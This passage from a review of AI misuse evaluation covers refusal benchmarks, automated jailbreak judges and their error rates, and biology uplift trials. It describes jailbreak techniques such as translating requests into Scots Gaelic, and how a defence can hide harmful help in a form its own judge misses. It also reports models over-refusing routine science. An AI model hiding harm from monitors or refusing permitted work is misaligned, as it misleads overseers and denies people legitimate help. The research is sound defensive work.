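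A private list can still contain poor requests. *SciHazard* (2026) criticises earlier lists on scientific hazards for drawing their questions from regulated substances or known jailbreak prompts, and for testing recall of facts instead of situations in which someone could act on the answer. This criticism supports the paper's case for its own benchmark, but it fits AdvBench and much of HarmBench's standard set reasonably well.

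### DualChem and ambiguous questions

Most of the questions a real attacker needs answered also have legitimate uses. Mazeika and colleagues filtered such questions out of HarmBench in several rounds because many students and researchers might have good reasons to ask them. This makes scoring simple, since a model should refuse every remaining request, but it also removes the cases in which a model needs judgement.

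DualChem tests those cases in chemistry. Scale AI built it with the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the US government's AI testing centre, and released it in October 2026. The company describes the results in a paper, *DualChem: Measuring LLM Uplift and Dual-Use Risk Awareness in Chemistry*, and in *Introducing DualChem*, a summary by its research lead, Sehwag (2026). Chemists wrote 600 questions, each of which could serve honest research or harm, on topics such as molecular design, synthesis and purification. Reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked the questions before Scale included them.

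More than 30 models answered about half of the questions correctly on average, and the best model scored about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% alone and about 48% with a model's help, roughly the same as the average model alone.

The models often identified a question as potentially dual-use and then answered it in full. Sehwag reports only a weak connection between recognising the risk and refusing. The models' severity ratings also agreed only weakly with experts' ratings.

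Answering isn't necessarily a failure, since a chemistry student should get help with a purification problem even if a poisoner could use the same advice. The pattern of refusals is more worrying. In an interview in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Sehwag says she expected models to refuse more when the risk was high and the benefit low, but the refusals did not follow this pattern. If this holds up, the models are not weighing risk against benefit in any way that affects whether they answer.

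AdvBench could not have revealed this, because all its requests are blatant. A model that refuses any request containing alarming words gets the same score as one that can identify dangerous requests. DualChem's questions, however, are kept private to prevent overfitting, so outside researchers can't yet judge how well the 600 questions represent what an attacker would ask.

Three other benchmarks support the same conclusion. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) built RefusalBench for biology. Each of its 47 sets has three prompts that frame a task the same way and differ only in biological risk, so any difference in refusals within a set reflects the risk. *CyberDualEval* (2026) asks for three kinds of help with each of 430 software vulnerabilities, from analysis to a working exploit. It scores an answer by how much it reduces the effort still needed for misuse, and concludes that current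 models don't distinguish low-risk from high-risk requests well enough. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. Refusals depended on the wording of a request instead of the biology, so the models refused a significant share of routine tasks and missed many concealed threats.

Lists of blatantly worded requests are a serious problem for evaluating refusal training. Training that makes a model more sensitive to alarming words will lower the attack success rate on such a list. But the model will also refuse more requests from scientists, and the training will do little against an attacker who words a request as a scientist would.

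### What fixed lists are good for

Fixed lists are still worth running because they take few resources to run and let researchers give many models the same test. HarmBench compared 33 models and 18 attacks and found no relation between a model's size and its robustness within a model family, which contradicted earlier work. It also found that no defence resisted every attack and no attack broke every model. These findings would have been very hard to establish from separate studies that used different lists.

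Lists are especially good at finding gross failures. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports results on 1,849 prompts for cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model gave violating answers to 44% of them. Every closed frontier model did so for under 16%, and the best two for under 1%. With so many prompts, sampling error can't account for a gap of that size. Whatever the list leaves out, a model that complies with 44% of it doesn't have strong safeguards. Even a very short list can be useful. Weidener and colleagues added 15 prompts that any model should refuse, and three models failed this check.

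Blatant requests are an advantage here because there is little dispute about the right response. The research company Artificial Analysis deliberately chose them for its safety index. The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, and leaves more nuanced harms for later (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). The index also includes harmless requests on the same subjects, since a model that refused everything would otherwise get the highest score. HarmBench has no such requests, so anyone reporting a mitigation's HarmBench result should also report an overrefusal test.

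Developers can also use a fixed list as a regression test, running the same requests after every update to check that nothing has got worse. The requests stay constant, so a change in the result reflects the model or the judge. OpenAI did something similar after the GAO's investigation. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that the company replayed the requests behind 325 of the reviewed responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model, which generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. Nobody outside OpenAI has verified this. Even if the result is accurate, the investigators had developed those requests against an older model, and an attacker facing Astra would write new ones.

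## Automated judges of refusal and harm

An attack success rate is only as accurate as the judge that labels the responses. If a defence changes how the judge labels responses, the attack success rate can fall even though the model gives just as much harmful help.

A judge can err by labeling a harmless response harmful (a false positive) or by missing a harmful one. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful responses it labels harmful.

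### Matching refusal phrases

The simplest judge receives only the response and searches it for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". It records a refusal if it finds one and a successful attack otherwise. This takes almost no computing power, and the same response always gets the same label.

Phrase matching counts any response without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if the response is gibberish, a change of subject or an empty promise to help. HarmBench tested it on harmless text unrelated to the request, and it gave the right label only 28% of the time. Phrase matching can also miss harm when a response opens with a refusal but then complies. It labeled 45% of those responses correctly.

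Both errors distort comparisons between defences. Circuit breaking turns harmful answers into nonsense, which phrase matching would count as a successful attack. R2D2 trains a model towards one fixed refusal sentence, so phrase matching would count its answer as a refusal even if harmful text followed.

### HarmBench's trained classifier

HarmBench uses a version of Llama 2 13B trained only to judge whether responses are harmful. The classifier takes the request and the response together and outputs yes or no. Under the labelling rules, a response that only discusses the requested behaviour doesn't count as harmful, nor does a vague or very short one. A harmful answer still counts as harmful if it comes with a warning. For copyright requests, a separate program compares the output with the protected text.

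HarmBench trained its classifier in 15 rounds. In each round, it collected 10,000 to 15,000 responses from a range of chat models and had GPT-4 label them. It then added the responses on which GPT-4 and the classifier disagreed to the training examples and retrained the classifier. The classifier therefore imitates GPT-4's judgement. Its advantage over GPT-4 is that anyone can run it and no company can change it without warning.

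On about 600 human-labeled responses, the classifier agreed with the human majority 93% of the time, compared with 70% for phrase matching. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) re-tested the classifier on the published set of 596 responses. The classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful responses, but 16.5% of those it flagged were harmless, so most of its errors were false positives.

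### StrongREJECT's scoring rubric

The third kind of judge is a general language model that follows written scoring instructions. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built the best-known example, which they mostly ran with GPT-4o-mini. The model reads the request and the response, reasons about them in writing, and then gives three ratings. One records whether the response is a refusal (1 or 0). The others rate how specific and how convincing it is, from 1 to 5, and the program rescales these two to run from 0 to 1. The final score is

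$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

A refusal scores 0 whatever else it contains. A willing but empty response also scores 0, because it gets the lowest rating for both specificity and convincingness. A response rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5)/2, or about 0.63. The rubric's typical error comes from rating how convincing a response is, since a confident answer full of wrong quantities can get a high score.

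To compare judges with people, Souly and colleagues collected responses to 60 requests under 17 jailbreaks. Few of the jailbreaks worked on the first three models they tried, so they added one whose safety training had been stripped out. Five people rated each response for how fully the jailbreak had worked, and the median became the reference. This gave 1,361 labelled responses. The table shows how some of the judges did on a scale from 0 to 1:

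| Judge | Average overstatement | Average error | Rank correlation with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| OpenAI moderation tool | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |

Phrase matching overstated success by almost half the scale. The last column compares how judges and humans ranked the jailbreaks against GPT-3.5 Turbo. The negative value for phrase matching means the jailbreaks it ranked highest tended to be ones that people ranked low, so it would have been a poor guide for choosing which jailbreaks to defend against.

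The moderation tool's moderate average error is misleading because most of the responses were harmless, and a judge that flags almost nothing does well on those. On responses that people rated above zero, its average error was 0.761.

StrongREJECT's lead over the HarmBench classifier is small, and Souly and colleagues were testing their own judge. Their comparison is much better evidence against phrase matching than for preferring one of these two judges over the other.

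### Why a response without a refusal can be useless

An earlier paper claimed that translating requests into Scots Gaelic had a 43% success rate against GPT-4. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, GPT-4 did not refuse, but its full responses were generally empty or incoherent and would have been of no use to an attacker.

"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" tests the hypothesis that jailbreaks often make a model less capable, using 37 jailbreaks in two experiments. The first applied them to harmful requests given to a model without safety training. That model would have answered anyway, so any drop in the score had to come from lower quality. The second applied them to 171 harmless MMLU questions given to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at avoiding refusals tended to lower performance most.

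An attacker who tried all 37 jailbreaks and kept the best response to each request would still have averaged a score of at least 0.95 on each of the three safety-trained models tested. A defence that blocked only the jailbreaks that produce useless answers would therefore substantially cut the phrase-matching success rate without lowering this attacker's score.

### How results differ between judges

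Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, compared six judges on 300 responses. Three experts labelled 200 responses to jailbreak prompts, and the other 100 were harmless examples that resembled harmful ones. The published error rates imply that about 110 of the 300 responses were harmful, or 37%. The last column, worked out from the same rates, gives the share that each judge would have reported:

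| Judge | Agreement with humans | False-positive rate | Missed harm | Share labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% | 74% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% | 49% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 40% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% | 42% |

Much of the HarmBench classifier's false-positive rate came from the 100 harmless examples. A test of only harmful requests would probably produce fewer false positives. Researchers now have newer judges, so these figures are mainly of historical interest, but many published results on defences date from this period.

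Gao's 2026 study found a similarly wide spread when it compared the HarmBench classifier with three small general models on the 596 responses. The general models received a short scoring prompt. People had labelled about 45% of the responses harmful. Calculated from Gao's figures, the share flagged as harmful would be 53% for the classifier and 36%, 8% and 3% for the general models. The general models were usually right when they flagged a response, but they caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful ones. Gao did not tune the prompt, so its wording may explain some of the misses.

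Gao also tested robustness by adding harmless text around unchanged harmful responses. Between 57% and 100% of the general models' correct "harmful" labels flipped under at least one such addition, although two of the three rates rest on fewer than 50 responses. The HarmBench classifier changed only 3.4% of its labels, but an attack that used its weights reversed 21 of 30 confident labels. Two people checked 80 of the reversed cases and, after settling five disagreements, concluded that all 80 were still harmful.

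Larger models with better instructions do considerably better. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses, one of 400 and one of 330. Five of the judges require a general language model, and Mu used the same one for all five. JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time on the first set and 95.2% on the second. StrongREJECT's rubric was next, at 89.5% and 93.0%. The HarmBench classifier reached 88.3% on the first set.

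Agreement rates can make a judge look more accurate than it is when most responses are harmless. The JailbreakBench judge agreed with people on 85.5% of the second set, but a program that labelled every response a failed attack would have reached 78%, because only 73 of the 330 attacks had succeeded. About a third of the responses that the judge flagged were false positives. The same judge had come first in JailbreakBench's own comparison using Llama 3 70B. Both the language model and the test responses were different this time, so a judge's accuracy in one study is a poor guide to its accuracy in another.

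The developers of JADES created the first of Mu's two datasets, so it could have favoured their judge. But JADES also came first on the second dataset, which came from the developers of a competing judge.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows that a good judge can perform badly under heavy attack. People labelled 6,642 responses that a small version of StrongREJECT's judge had flagged as harmful, and they considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. The same version had shown almost no bias in Souly and colleagues' own test.

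Some attacks sample up to 10,000 responses to a request and keep the one a judge rates most likely to be harmful. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, and its errors are independent. After 1,000 harmless responses, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. A false positive makes the attack count as a success even though the model gave no harmful help.

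The researchers then balanced the harmful and harmless responses and ran four other judges on them, including the HarmBench classifier. On average, these judges did only slightly better than chance. That result may not hold in ordinary use, because every response in the sample had already triggered one judge, so the sample left out the plain refusals that are easiest to label.

### How a judge's errors can create an improvement

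The effect of these errors on a reported result follows from a short formula. If t is the true share of harmful responses, s the judge's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate, then

$$\text{measured rate} = s \times t + f \times (1 - t)$$

The first term counts the harmful responses that the judge catches, and the second counts the harmless ones that it flags by mistake.

Take an invented example in which 40% of a model's responses under attack are harmful, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The measured rate is

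$$0.90 \times 0.40 + 0.05 \times 0.60 = 0.39$$

Now suppose that a defence changes only the style of the responses, perhaps by surrounding harmful answers with polite warnings. The true rate is still 40%, but the judge now catches only half of the harmful responses:

$$0.50 \times 0.40 + 0.05 \times 0.60 = 0.23$$

The measured attack success rate has fallen from 39% to 23%, even though the attacks work as well as before. A drop in sensitivity this large is realistic for some judges, given how easily harmless text reversed the general models' labels in Gao's test.

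Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$t = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{s - f}$$

Before the defence, the correction gives (0.39 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 40%. After it, the sensitivity falls to 50%, and the correction gives (0.23 − 0.05)/(0.50 − 0.05) = 40% again. Assuming the sensitivity was still 90% would give 21% and wrongly suggest that the defence had nearly halved the harm. The correction needs accurate error rates, which researchers have to measure separately for the defended model.

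Gao recommends a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. For the HarmBench classifier, this lowers the rate from 53% to 44%, close to the true 45%, because the classifier misses very little harm. The correction cannot restore harm that a judge missed, as Gao acknowledges, so the 8% rate measured with the general model would stay at about 8%.

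Precision also changes with the amount of harm in the data. With the same error rates, the classifier would give a rate of about 20% for a well-defended model whose true rate was 5%. Multiplying that figure by the old precision would give 17%, still more than three times the true rate.

### Real improvements that a judge hides

False positives can make a good defence look weak. Let s be the share of harmful answers the judge flags as harmful, and f the share of harmless answers it flags. If these rates stay the same, the measured rate of harmful answers falls by s − f times the fall in the true rate. For the HarmBench classifier in the JailbreakBench comparison, s − f is 0.873 − 0.268, or about 0.6, so a real fall of 30 points would appear as a fall of 18. Even a model that never gave a harmful answer would have a measured rate of about 27%.

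The distortion is larger if the defence causes false positives. Suppose a developer trains a model to replace harmful answers with safe information on the same subject. The true rate of harmful answers falls from 40% to 10%, but the judge misclassifies much of the safe information as compliance, so its false-positive rate rises from 5% to 30%. If the judge's sensitivity is 90%, the measured rate falls only from 39% to 36%. A developer who relied on this judge would probably abandon an effective defence in favour of blunt refusals.

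Small errors in this direction occur in practice. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), people checked 97 of the judge's labels and found five errors, all false positives. In one test, the human raters found harm in all 20 responses without the defence and in none of the 18 with it, so the defence was at least as effective as the judge's labels suggested.

### Training a defence against its own judge

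A false improvement is more likely when developers use the same judge for training and for the final score. If they reward a model whenever the judge labels its response harmless, the model can earn the reward by withholding harmful help or by giving that help in a form the judge misses. Both would get the same score from the judge. Developers who train many versions and keep the one with the lowest attack success rate run the same risk, because this selects for versions whose harmful answers the judge misses.

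HarmBench and JailbreakBench both guard against this. HarmBench provides a second classifier for development and forbids tuning on the one that produces the final score. The separation is incomplete, because the development classifier also made 26 of the final classifier's 41 errors on the validation set. A defence that learned to exploit the development classifier's mistakes would probably benefit from some of them in the final test. Chao and colleagues do not allow submissions to use JailbreakBench's judge at all, and they reserve the right to check submitted attacks by hand.

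Studies of judges mostly examine attacks, so it is still unclear how often defences exploit their judges' errors. But Gao's attack on the HarmBench classifier shows that a search with access to a judge's weights can find many errors, and training a defence against an open-weight judge is that kind of search.

### What human labels, several judges and published error rates can repair

Human labels can show whether a defence changes the judge's sensitivity if they cover responses from the model with and without the defence, including responses the judge did not flag. Labelling only flagged responses, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* did, measures false positives but can't show how much harm the judge missed.

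Estimating a judge's sensitivity takes much more human labelling when a defence works. If 2% of a model's responses are harmful, people have to label about 5,000 random responses to find 100 harmful ones. Even with 100, an estimated sensitivity of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

Human labellers also make mistakes. JailbreakBench's three experts agreed on about 95% of responses. In two of the five disagreements in Gao's check, the same kind of added text that misled the automated judges had also misled one labeller.

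Requiring several judges to agree can reduce false positives but increase the number of successful jailbreaks missed. For its *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI counts a jailbreak attempt as successful only if it passes three automated checks: the response complies, it addresses the attacker's goal, and it contains enough of the harmful content that FAR.AI listed in advance for that request. Measured against 600 human labels, this combination had a false-positive rate of 2.3%, but it missed 23.6% of successful attempts overall and 33% of those in biology.

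These misses affect the leaderboard's main result because a jailbreak counts as universal in a subject only if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests. If the checks miss a third of the successes in biology, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average, too low to count. The best jailbreaks may produce clearer answers that the checks catch more often, and FAR.AI found ten universal biology jailbreaks for an older Grok model. Still, finding none is weaker evidence of safety in biology than in cybersecurity, where the checks missed 11.4% of successes.

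Using several judges helps most when they make different errors. On the *MultiBreak* (2026) benchmark, a GPT-based judge had few false positives but agreed poorly with people, whereas Llama Guard flagged many harmless answers. A defence that looks good under both is more credible than one that looks good under either alone. But judges often have related origins, so their agreement can reflect a shared mistake. HarmBench's classifier was trained on GPT-4's labels, and all three of FAR.AI's checks use the same language model.

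Readers can apply the correction themselves if researchers publish each judge's false positive and miss rates separately. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) reports both rates for each judge on StrongREJECT and HarmBench data. A single agreement figure isn't enough, because the errors of a judge with 90% agreement could be mostly false positives, which raise the measured rate, or mostly misses, which lower it.

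### Whether the technical content is correct

Human labels generally don't record whether a harmful answer is technically correct, so better agreement with them can't establish correctness. HarmBench counts faulty code as a success. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* likewise marked instructions harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the instructions would fail. FAR.AI's labellers were experienced at attacking models but were not subject experts. They required an answer to be specific and consistent enough for an expert to assess its accuracy, but didn't assess it themselves.

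StrongREJECT's rubric rates how specific and convincing an answer is, but a wrong protocol can be both. Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. This makes the responses easy for people to check, but their comparison therefore didn't test the judge on specialist questions.

The gap is especially serious for unlearning and data filtering, because a model without the relevant facts may still invent a detailed procedure, as RMU models sometimes do. A judge that scores compliance would count this as a full success for the attacker, even though the procedure might not work, and the results would show no benefit from the mitigation.

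Checking whether an answer is correct requires subject experts, who work slowly and have to handle the hazardous answers. Only trials with people can show whether a correct answer would help someone complete the task.

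## Human trials: how far benchmark scores predict help to novices

Two studies published in February 2026 measured how much AI models help people with little training in biology. In one, novices answered benchmark questions far more accurately when they could use models. In the other, novices with models were no more likely to complete a sequence of laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet, although the trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. Both studies used models from mid-2025, which are weaker than today's. Neither compared the same model with and without a mitigation, so they don't measure how much a mitigation reduces uplift. They show that a model can get a very high benchmark score and still give novices little practical help.

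### Benchmarks closer to laboratory work

WMDP mostly tests factual knowledge. Two other benchmarks that developers often report are closer to the problems people meet in a laboratory. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) tests how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong, often with an image to interpret. Its questions are meant to be impossible to answer by searching the internet, and many depend on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and seldom write down. LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is a broader set of multiple-choice questions about biology research, covering finding facts in papers, reading figures, working with DNA sequences and spotting mistakes in protocols.

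Ho and Berg, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, consider VCT much more informative about real biological risk than LAB-Bench or WMDP. VCT targets tacit knowledge that would help someone make an animal pathogen. LAB-Bench uses published information about biology in general, and its developers did not design it to measure dangerous abilities. Ho and Berg also find its questions more artificial. For the protocol questions, the developers inserted errors into public protocols and asked models to find them. Real mistakes may look different, and an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

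VCT is also harder to pass by guessing. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used a version in which each question lists 4 to 10 statements and a correct answer must select all the true ones and no others. Random guessing on n statements succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is 6.3% for four statements and 0.1% for ten, compared with 25% for a WMDP question.

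Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on VCT questions in their own specialities. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the experts. xAI has since reported VCT scores of up to 67.4% for its Grok models. In June 2025, Ho and Berg judged that WMDP and LAB-Bench were largely saturated but VCT was not. LAB-Bench may be less saturated than they judged, since models scored only 60.5% on the 28 LAB-Bench questions that Zhang and colleagues used.

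VCT still doesn't test whether a novice could get the same help. Experts write the questions in technical language, so the model receives a precise description of the problem. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that novices may not know what to ask next and may not recognise a wrong answer. They tested novices in a real laboratory.

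### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The research nonprofit Active Site ran the trial in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 76 to use only the internet. Active Site offered 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory.

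The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Three made up the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA fragments (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The other two were accurate pipetting and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each came from.

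The models ran without safety classifiers, though they may still have had refusal training. The trial therefore comes close to measuring uplift before mitigation.

Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by about two and a half. One more success in the group with models would have made the two rates almost equal.

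The table combines the success rates in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology* with the ratios that Hong and colleagues report:

| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
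| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the one for cell culture comes close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the cell culture difference was significant, at 80% with models and 63% without. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it excludes people who dropped out after random assignment, and the researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks.

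To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences in difficulty and in participants' skill. They estimate that access to AI models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. They added this analysis because so few people had completed the tasks, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance. Still, the interval's upper limit suggests that access is unlikely to triple the success rate on a typical task.

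People with models also got further through the tasks, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The steps are not independent, because someone who never starts a task also fails all of its later steps, so the count is weaker evidence than it sounds. An analysis of how far each person got puts the probability that models helped at 81% to 96%, depending on the task. Models probably gave a modest benefit on individual tasks, but their effect on the whole sequence remains unknown.

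Part of the uncertainty comes from differences in participants' ability. If success at cloning were unrelated to success at virus production, at most about 2% of the internet group would have completed the core sequence (0.18 × 0.12), but 6.6% did. The same few people tended to succeed at several tasks, so the main result depends heavily on which group they happened to join.

### Wrong advice and unused help

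The participants' conversations with the models suggest why the benefit varied between tasks. Hong and colleagues found that people could get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture from the models. For cloning, the models had to analyse DNA sequences and recommend specific fragments and reagents, and they often got these wrong. People with models submitted their first request for cloning materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the correct materials at about the same rate.

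A benchmark gives a wrong answer zero points, but in a laboratory a wrong answer can waste days of work and leave a novice worse off than if the model had refused. A benchmark score therefore doesn't fully reflect how much bad advice lowers an attacker's chance of success.

Participants may also have missed help that the models could have given. Of the participants with access to models, 40% never uploaded an image for analysis. METR, where one of the trial's senior authors works, argues that trials may understate a model's practical value because many people are slow to learn how to use it. Heavier users in this trial had somewhat higher odds of succeeding at cell culture, but the estimate is too imprecise to settle the question (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73).

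Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. This makes sense for skills such as judging whether cells look healthy, which are easier to show than to describe. Over the eight weeks, participants who had models became less convinced that the models helped, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

In a companion survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core sequence. They overestimated both groups' completion rates and the difference that models would make. According to METR, several people lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat after seeing the trial's result.

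The trial is a proxy for a real attack. Active Site removed obstacles an attacker would face by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying the cloning, and using a virus that is easier to produce than influenza. But an attacker might work for much longer than 156 hours, be more strongly motivated, and study outside the laboratory, which the trial prohibited. Before the results were published, Ho and Berg warned that laboratory studies could overestimate or underestimate uplift for reasons like these.

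### Novices who used models on benchmark questions

Zhang and colleagues, mostly from Scale AI and SecureBio, gave novices eight sets of digital tasks, including VCT, LAB-Bench, two other tests of practical biology and several long coding problems. Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating between having access to models and having only the internet. Another 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds typically did one coding task each, with or without models. Time limits ranged from 1.5 to 13 hours.

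The paper reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. It also says that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is closer to three and a half times. The interval is for an odds ratio, and a rise from 5% to 18% gives almost exactly the reported figure:

$$\frac{0.18/0.82}{0.05/0.95} \approx 4.17$$

The 4.16 is therefore probably an odds ratio, which at these accuracy levels is somewhat larger than the ratio of the percentages.

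Novices scored much higher with models. On VCT, they scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, while experts without models scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them, while experts scored 31.0%. Experts still outscored novices with models on a test of molecular biology techniques, 32.5% to 25.3%. All these written tests relied on the same ten novices, so it is less certain that other novices would gain as much.

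Models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices with models. The novices evidently failed to ask for some correct answers, or received them and chose something else. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general test, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants found some of that test's questions online, so this is weak evidence that people improve on a model's answers.

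On a long virology task, however, novices scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them, which is not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the published paper on which the task was based, and they suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage. Only about 15 people did the task, and part of the instructions was missing by mistake. If their explanation is right, though, much of the models' help consisted of finding the right source, which would support O'Brien and colleagues' argument that a model gives limited uplift to someone who already has the relevant passage.

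### Why the safeguards finding doesn't measure safeguards

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. The evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that current safety techniques hardly reduce dangerous use.

After each task, participants wrote at least a paragraph about how it had gone, guided by questions such as when the model had been unhelpful or frustrating. The researchers never asked them directly about safeguards. A language model labelled the comments and found signs of difficulty with safeguards for 10.4% of participants. The other 89.6% includes people who didn't mention safeguards at all. Their silence is some evidence that refusals were not a major nuisance, because the questions invited complaints.

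The labels also have problems. The published percentages fit whole numbers out of 77, but only 57 people took part in the whole study, so the researchers seem to have counted some people more than once. A separate label for refusals by a model was applied to 22.1% of participants in the condition without models, who should have had no model to refuse them.

Even accurate answers to a direct question would not have measured the safeguards' effect. Most participants were asking for help with test questions, many of which a safeguard might have no reason to block. Some participants had experience testing models or writing prompts, and participants could switch between models from several companies. When the researchers ran four models on the long virology task without human users, two refused most or all of the prompts. A participant who met such a refusal could have asked another model.

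To measure the safeguards' effect, the researchers would have needed another group using the same models without safeguards. A similar score in that group would have meant that the safeguards had little effect on these tasks, while a much higher score would have meant that they were effective even though few people complained about them.

Comparing the two studies cannot fill this gap. The Active Site trial ran without safety classifiers, while Zhang and colleagues' participants used models with safeguards. But the tasks and participants also differed, so nobody can tell how much of the difference in results comes from the safeguards.

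### How both studies can be right

The 95% interval for Zhang and colleagues' main result starts at 2.63, and the interval for Active Site's pooled estimate ends at 2.62. The two estimates are for slightly different ratios, but chance alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap between them.

The main reason is probably that giving an answer differs from carrying out a procedure. In Zhang and colleagues' study, most tasks ended when participants submitted an answer, which they could copy from a model. In the laboratory, people had to turn advice into physical work, notice when something had gone wrong and recover from it, and a model's correct answers help with only part of that.

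A high benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that a model will help novices in practice. Models that outperformed most expert virologists on VCT did not clearly help novices finish the core sequence. This fits Ho and Berg's view that good benchmark results are ambiguous. The trial doesn't test their other claim, that poor results are reassuring, because the models available to participants were among the best of their time.

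The studies also suggest that a mitigation could greatly lower a benchmark score without reducing uplift much. It may remove knowledge that novices weren't managing to use. On the molecular biology test, for instance, the models contained far more knowledge than the novices got out of them. The models' advice on cloning was also often wrong, so removing their knowledge of it might make little difference to a novice.

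A model could also score at chance on WMDP and still teach a novice to grow cells. Cell culture, where the laboratory gain was clearest, is a routine technique with many legitimate uses, and unlearning and data filtering aim to preserve this kind of ordinary biology. Conversely, a mitigation that made a model worse at explaining routine laboratory work could reduce uplift without changing its WMDP score.

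Estimating how closely scores track uplift would require a trial that assigned people to models with different scores. Active Site's participants could use any model from three developers and switch between them, so the trial gives one uplift estimate for all the models together. It can't show whether VCT or any other benchmark meets the standard Vaccaro and colleagues suggest for a predictive proxy, an R² above 0.25.

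### How many people a trial would need

The Active Site trial was too small because success was much rarer than its designers expected. They had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core sequence, a difference that about 75 people per group could detect. At the actual success rates of 5% to 7%, the trial needed to be much larger.

The number needed depends on the two success rates, p₁ and p₂, and on the trial's power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, a standard approximation for the number of people per group is

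$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Detecting a rise from 6% to 12% therefore takes

$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times (0.0564 + 0.1056)}{0.06^2} \approx 353$$

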